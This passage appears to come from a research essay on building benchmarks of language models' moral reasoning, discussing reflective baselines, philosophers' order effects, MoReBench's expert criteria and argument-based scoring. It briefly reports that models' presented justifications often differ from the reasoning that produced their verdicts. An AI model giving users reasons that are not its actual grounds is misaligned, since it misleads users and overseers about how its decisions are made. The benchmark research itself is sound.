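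An asymmetry survives if the final answers meet three conditions. The gap between the cases must be statistically clear and at least half its original size. Most participants who answer the two cases differently must say the feature justifies the difference. The result must also be similar regardless of which case and which argument came first. Half is an arbitrary threshold, so the designer has to choose it before seeing any data.

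Suppose 200 people go through the procedure with the chairman stories. At first, 82% call the harm intentional and 23% call the help intentional, as in Knobe's experiment. Afterwards, the shares fall to 35% and 22%. If 30 people now call only the harm intentional and 4 call only the help intentional, the remaining gap of 13 points has a margin of error of about 5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But it is less than a quarter of the original gap, so the asymmetry hasn't survived.

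The designer can also see from these invented figures that people stopped calling the harm intentional. If they had instead started calling the help intentional, the gap would also have shrunk, but the baseline would favor the opposite answer. Classifying an asymmetry as an error wouldn't show the designer which of the two answers to favor.

Switching the baseline from people's first answers to their final ones reverses the models' ranking. The mean absolute error of the 23/23 model, which calls each effect intentional 23% of the time, falls from 0.295 to 0.065. The error of the copy, which reproduces people's first answers exactly, rises from 0 to 0.24.

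Two experiments suggest that the steps can change people's judgments. In *The Role of Moral Commitments in Moral Judgment*, Tania Lombrozo (2009) gave 336 people trolley problems and asked about their general moral views. When she presented contrasting cases side by side, only people with consequentialist views moderated their judgments. Comparison apparently helps people apply a view they already hold, rather than pushing everyone to treat the cases alike. In *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) tested arguments about consensual incest between adult siblings. A strong argument in the siblings' defense persuaded people more than a weak one did, but only if they had extra time to deliberate. Participants in step 3 should therefore have to wait before they can answer.

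### Order effects in philosophers

Philosophers have already done much of what ordinary participants have to do in the procedure. If reflection removed irrelevant influences, philosophers' judgments should be fairly free of them.

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether the order of moral scenarios affects philosophers' judgments less than other people's. They gave scenarios about double effect, acts and omissions, and moral luck (the influence of chance outcomes on how we judge people) in different orders to more than 300 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and to larger groups of other academics and of non-academics. The order affected the philosophers' judgments about as much as everyone else's.

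The researchers then asked participants whether they accepted general principles such as the doctrine of double effect. The philosophers' answers depended substantially on the order in which they had just read the scenarios. This is particularly troubling for reflective equilibrium, because if the order affected a philosopher's judgments and she adjusts her principles to fit them, as Rawls recommends, the order also affects her principles.

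In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that encouraging philosophers to reflect before answering did not reduce the effects of order or wording on their judgments. They presented trolley cases in different orders and described a choice between two responses to a deadly disease in terms of either lives saved or lives lost. To test whether the effects came from answering too quickly, they made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. The effects were also no smaller in philosophers who reported expertise on these issues or said they already had a stable opinion.

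Regina Rini replied to the 2012 study in *How Not to Test for Philosophical Expertise* (2015). Philosophers know the trolley cases and the principles behind them, while most other people are seeing them for the first time, so the two groups aren't doing the same task. A philosopher may be trying to remember what she has said before, and her expertise might show only on unfamiliar cases. This is a reason to write new cases for a baseline, but it is harder to use to defend the philosophers' answers to the familiar cases, which they have thought about most.

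Later results are slightly more favorable to experts. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2022), Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested ethicists and laypeople for five known biases. The ethicists also showed some of the biases, but they were a little less prone to others than laypeople were.

Joanna Demaree-Cotton (2016) argues in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* that such effects can be real and still leave most judgments unchanged. If reversing the order of presentation moves the share of people who approve of an action from 60% to 40%, at least a fifth of respondents would have answered differently, but the other four fifths may well have given the same answer in either order. In a benchmark, an effect of this size could still double a 20-point asymmetry or remove it. The designer can prevent this by averaging over both orders, and can also report how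 far apart the two results were.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman studied an influence that nearly everyone considers irrelevant. Their work doesn't show that philosophers are equally bad at judging whether a feature such as omission is relevant, because for that question they can draw on arguments that most people have never heard.

### The reflection defense

Some philosophers reject surveys of quick answers altogether because they think only judgments that follow careful, conceptually rigorous reflection matter to philosophy. According to this *reflection defense*, Knobe's participants in the park couldn't tell us much about intentional action. If that is right, replacing folk answers with reflective judgments should often change the answers that models are scored against.

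In *On Second Thought* (2021), Markus Kneer, David Colaço, Joshua Alexander and Edouard Machery tested whether careful reflection changes people's judgments about philosophical cases. Across five studies with more than 1,800 participants, they prompted some people to reflect carefully and compared their judgments with those of people in the usual survey conditions. The two groups judged the cases in the same way.

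A defender can reply that by reflection philosophers mean comparing cases, hearing objections and revising one's views over a long time, which is more than a prompt to think carefully asks for. The reply is fair, and Paxton and colleagues' result supports it, since time made a difference there when combined with a good argument. But it makes the defense hard to test, and anyone who relies on it should say how much reflection is enough. Nobody will know how far the answers would move until researchers run something like the five steps on the chairman stories or on acts and omissions. A designer who has time only for a brief prompt may as well use the folk response distribution and label it as such.

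### Expert reasoning under lay assessment

A designer can use experts to assess how well a model reasons instead of asking them which answer is right. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, explain the difference with an analogy. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would still be poor at mathematics, because it would repeat their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller.

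They divide moral reasoning into five tasks: finding the morally relevant features of a situation, weighing them, explaining why they matter, reaching an overall judgment, and noticing what further information would help. In their first experiment, six language models and a group of laypeople answered questions about 12 published stories. Another 590 people compared the responses two at a time and chose the better one for each task. No model did significantly worse than the laypeople on any task. On finding relevant features, the estimates imply that people would prefer GPT-4o's response to the lay one about 58% of the time.

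The second experiment used 12 new stories that hid the relevant features among irrelevant details and avoided morally loaded words. This time, three of the models did significantly worse than laypeople at finding the relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the weakest, would lose about 59% of comparisons. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, but the contrast between the experiments is a reason for caution about matched pairs, which usually make the relevant feature obvious. A model may handle omissions well when a story is about little else but overlook them in a long account of a real decision.

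The second experiment also included professional philosophers. The 586 people who compared the responses didn't rate the philosophers' significantly better than the laypeople's on any of the five tasks. This may be partly because Kilov and colleagues used the best response to each story and had more lay responses to choose from, which gave laypeople more chances to produce a good one. The assessors were also laypeople, who may not value what philosophical training adds, and they agreed only moderately. On average, 73% chose the more popular response in a comparison, but the average would be 64% if eight people chose at random. The result shows that a baseline of expert reasoning and a lay assessment of reasoning can produce quite different scores, but it doesn't show that philosophers reason no better than other people.

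### Criteria written by experts

In MoReBench, the experts write the grading criteria themselves. Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues (2025) recruited 53 people with a doctorate or professional experience relating to moral philosophy, who wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. In some dilemmas a person wants advice, and in others an AI system has to decide what to do. Each criterion is worth 1 to 3 points, and is positive if it describes something a good response should contain and negative if it describes a fault. A response earns the points by meeting a positive criterion or avoiding the fault in a negative one, and its score is the share of all available points it earns.

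In one dilemma, a Himalayan expedition leader's strongest climber shows early signs of altitude sickness. Turning back would protect the climber but end a study that might help patients. The 20 criteria include weighing the research against a colleague's well-being (+3), considering the lost grant funding (+2), and stating a clear conclusion (+3). A response loses credit if it claims that one option is universally correct (−3). The weights add up to 51, so a criterion with a weight of 2 is worth about 4% of the score.

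A language model judges whether a response meets each criterion. Its judgments matched an expert's about as well as a second expert's did (77 versus 75 on F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 100).

Chiu and colleagues don't want the criteria to favor either side of a dilemma, so they tested for bias in 30 cases. In each case, one group of experts wrote a high-quality argument for a randomly assigned conclusion, and a second group argued for the opposite. The two groups' arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, and the difference was not significant.

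However, this test couldn't have detected the problem it was meant to rule out. The first group's conclusions were assigned at random, so if every set of criteria had given one of the two conclusions an unfair advantage of 20 points, each group would have argued for the favored conclusion in about half of the cases, and the averages would still have been nearly equal. A better test would measure the size of the difference within each case, ignoring its direction, and compare it with the difference between two equally good arguments for the same conclusion.

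Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that MoReBench underestimates models. They asked models to write criteria for a dilemma, as the experts had done, and then measured how much of the experts' content the models' criteria captured. The table shows results for 100 dilemmas, alongside the score of each model's ordinary answers.

| Model | Experts' content captured by the model's criteria (%) | Score of the model's open answers |
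|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |

A model can evidently list many considerations that it leaves out of an answer. A model that never mentions the difference between acting and not acting may still be able to identify it, and a designer can check by asking.

The high capture rates call for some caution, because two small and fairly old models did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even small models may know nearly everything the experts listed, or the test may be too easy, since a judge only had to find one entry in a long list that made the same underlying point. Scoring each list against the experts' criteria for a different dilemma would show how much of the match comes from entries that fit almost any case.

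Zhu and Lazar also found fault with the experts' criteria. MoReBench's instructions require criteria that most good responses would meet, whatever line of argument they take. GPT-5.4, the strictest of three models that Zhu and Lazar compared, judged that 5,043 of 11,450 criteria (44%) broke this rule. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, all three models agreed that 23.8% of the experts' criteria broke it, compared with 5.8% of criteria written by models. The true rate for the experts' criteria may well be closer to 23.8% than to 44%.

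When Zhu and Lazar replaced the faulty criteria with more general ones, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. They take this as evidence that the original wording had lowered the scores. The wording was partly responsible, but the new criteria are also easier to meet. One original criterion required a response to explain that refusing medication would leave a therapist with no clear way forward. Under the replacement, the response has to address the practical implications of declining medication, which almost any sensible answer would do. The five models Zhu and Lazar examined more closely met between 94% and 97% of the rewritten criteria, so these criteria can hardly distinguish a good reasoner from an average one.

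### What expert criteria do with an asymmetry

A criterion about an asymmetry can require one of three things. When a doctor asks whether withdrawing a treatment is worse than never starting it, a criterion might require the response to mention that one is an act and the other an omission, to explain whether this matters, or to conclude that withdrawing is worse. The table shows which of these invented criteria each of four possible responses would meet.

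| Response | Mentions the difference | Explains whether it matters | Concludes that withdrawing is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Worse", with an argument about acts and omissions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Equally bad", with a reply to that argument | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Worse", with no reason | No | No | Yes |
| "Equally bad", without noticing the difference | No | No | No |

The last column works like a majority label, except that an expert chose the answer. The middle column separates a model that has considered the distinction and rejected it from a model that missed it. No score for verdicts can do this, because both models give the same answer.

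MoReBench's rules mostly exclude criteria of the last kind. Reviewers must remove any criterion that assumes a claim that a substantial portion of moral philosophers reject. But a criterion may still specify a definitive answer, which is expected more often when an AI system has to act by itself. Under the instructions, a good response also doesn't highlight morally irrelevant factors, so an expert who thinks the difference between acts and omissions is irrelevant could deduct points from a response for bringing it up.

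The paper on MoReBench prints about two dozen of the 23,018 criteria, and none of them mentions intention, omission or side effects. The nearest published example, quoted by Zhu and Lazar, concerns a music journalist, Alex, who has to decide whether to write about a band after credible allegations against its singer. One of the experts' criteria is that a response should acknowledge that readers would be the "immediate cause" of any benefit to the band if they chose to support it after reading the article. This is close to the distinction between doing something and making it possible for others to do it. A response meets the criterion by making the point, whether or not it concludes that Alex should write the article.

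GPT-5.4's own criteria for this dilemma contained nothing equivalent. One example can't show that models tend to overlook such distinctions, but a designer who has a model write the criteria to save money should check the contested items separately, because a model with a capture rate of 88% could still miss these distinctions.

A consequentialist can write a very good response about the treatment without mentioning acts and omissions. If most good responses should meet each criterion, a strict reviewer would therefore remove one that requires mentioning them. Responses would then neither gain nor lose points for how they handle the asymmetry. This is fair to both sides, but the score would no longer measure whether a model understands the dispute.

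A conditional criterion avoids this problem. For example: "If the response treats the two options differently, it explains why the difference between them matters. If it treats them alike, it answers the best argument for treating them differently." Good responses on both sides can meet this criterion, but a response that only calls the options "equally bad" fails. A consequentialist has to address a consideration she rejects, which is reasonable to expect when the question is about that consideration.

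Chiu and colleagues also had experts write separate criteria for five moral theories, with 30 dilemmas for each, and told the models which theory to apply. As they define it, Kantian ethics forbids treating others merely as means, so a model applying it could justifiably judge harm as a means more harshly than harm as a side effect. Under utilitarianism, a model should judge equal harms alike. The final answers of 14 models averaged 77.4 on Kantian ethics and 76.0 on utilitarianism, but 68.8 on a theory that derives morality from bargaining between self-interested people. A lower score under one theory may only mean that the model has learned less about it.

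### Scoring how well a model defends its verdict

Criteria written in advance can't anticipate every good argument. In *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models*, Julia Haas and colleagues (2026) propose another way to look beyond the answer. They distinguish *moral performance*, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from *moral competence*, which is giving them because of morally relevant considerations. A model might produce answers that look like the result of moral reasoning through an entirely different process, so they recommend tests designed to expose such imitations. Measuring performance on a contested pair requires taking a side, but a designer can still look for signs of competence.

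Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, turned this idea into a scoring method that needs no correct verdict. It has four phases:

1. The model reads a dilemma and gives a verdict. The researchers collect the reasoning that came before the verdict and the justification that the model presents with it.
2. A second model identifies the type of argument, such as an argument from consequences or from an established rule, and asks the standard critical questions for that type. For an argument from consequences, one such question is how likely the consequences are.
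3. The first model answers the questions.
4. Two judge models rate the answers. They check whether the claims are acceptable, whether they are relevant to the conclusion, and whether together they give enough reason to accept it.

The researchers applied it to nine models and 200 ambiguous dilemmas from MoralChoice. The models' defenses of their verdicts scored well above the minimum on every measure. Most failures occurred because the models' claims, taken together, didn't give enough reason for the conclusion, and these failures were associated with hedging. The reasoning before the verdict was stronger than the justification presented with it. In at least 20% of the dilemmas for each model, the reasoning and the justification used different types of argument, so the reasons a user reads may not be the ones that led to the verdict.

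This method gives no points for siding with the majority. A model that calls withdrawing treatment worse than withholding it and a model that calls the two equally bad can both score well. The method would also be fairer than a frame-consistency test to someone who refuses both to order a killing and to prevent one, because she could explain the principle behind both refusals. A model doesn't lose points merely for changing its position under questioning. Henselmans and colleagues record such changes separately, because a new consideration can be a good reason to revise a view.

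However, the method handles one dilemma at a time, so a model could defend two verdicts well using principles that contradict each other. To test an asymmetry, a designer would have to present both cases together and add a critical question about what justifies the difference, or the lack of one. The model would then go through much the same process as the human participants in a reflective baseline.

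A model can also defend a bad position skillfully. Henselmans and colleagues cite evidence that leading models are now more persuasive than expert human debaters, and their judges were two of the nine language models under test. The judges agreed on 89.6% of decisions about whether a defense had failed, but both might overrate fluent arguments. A designer can check for this by instructing a model to defend something nobody believes, such as that turning the trolley is permissible only on weekdays. If that defense scores nearly as well as a defense of double effect, the method is measuring debating skill.

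### Choosing the experts and keeping their disagreements

Any expert baseline depends on who selects the experts. Kilov and colleagues found their philosophers through their own professional networks and looked for specialists in analytic moral philosophy, the tradition that produced the trolley problem. Of MoReBench's 53 experts, 83% came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, and 74% were men. A different group might have listed other considerations, such as duties to family or community. Lee and colleagues avoided recruitment by having a language model play five kinds of philosopher, but this substitutes the model's version of each theory for what its defenders would say.

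Experts also disagree, and a benchmark can easily hide this. In MoReBench, one expert writes the criteria for a dilemma, another edits them, and the score is based on the edited version. The score doesn't reflect any disagreement between the two about whether to include a consideration. This hardly matters when the second expert merges duplicate criteria, but on a contested asymmetry the disagreement is the most useful thing the experts could contribute.

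In David Bourget and David Chalmers's large survey of professional philosophers, reported in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023), 63% favored turning the trolley in Switch and 13% opposed it. In Footbridge, 22% favored pushing the man and 56% opposed it. The rest were undecided or gave some other answer. Among those who took a side, about 83% would turn the trolley and 28% would push the man, a gap of 55 points. The gap was 30 points in Awad and colleagues' survey of the public, so a benchmark that used the philosophers' judgments as its baseline would include a larger asymmetry than one that used the public's.

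The comparison is rough because the two surveys worded their questions differently, but it suggests that an expert baseline wouldn't necessarily help a model that rejects an asymmetry. A symmetric model's average error on this pair is at least 0.15 against the public's answers and at least 0.27 against the philosophers' answers. Philosophers may see a real moral difference more clearly than the public does. Or they may have learned the standard answers to two famous cases, or people who find such distinctions convincing may be more likely to become philosophers.

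Using the expert majority's answer as the correct label would count the 22% of experts who would push as mistaken. They know the arguments against their view and still hold it, so a model that agrees with them shouldn't lose points for its verdict alone. The designer can publish the share of experts who give each answer alongside the public's first and final answers, and use the experts' reasons on both sides as grading criteria. A model can then earn full marks for its reasoning whichever side it takes, and readers can see how many people at each level of reflection or training would agree with its verdict.
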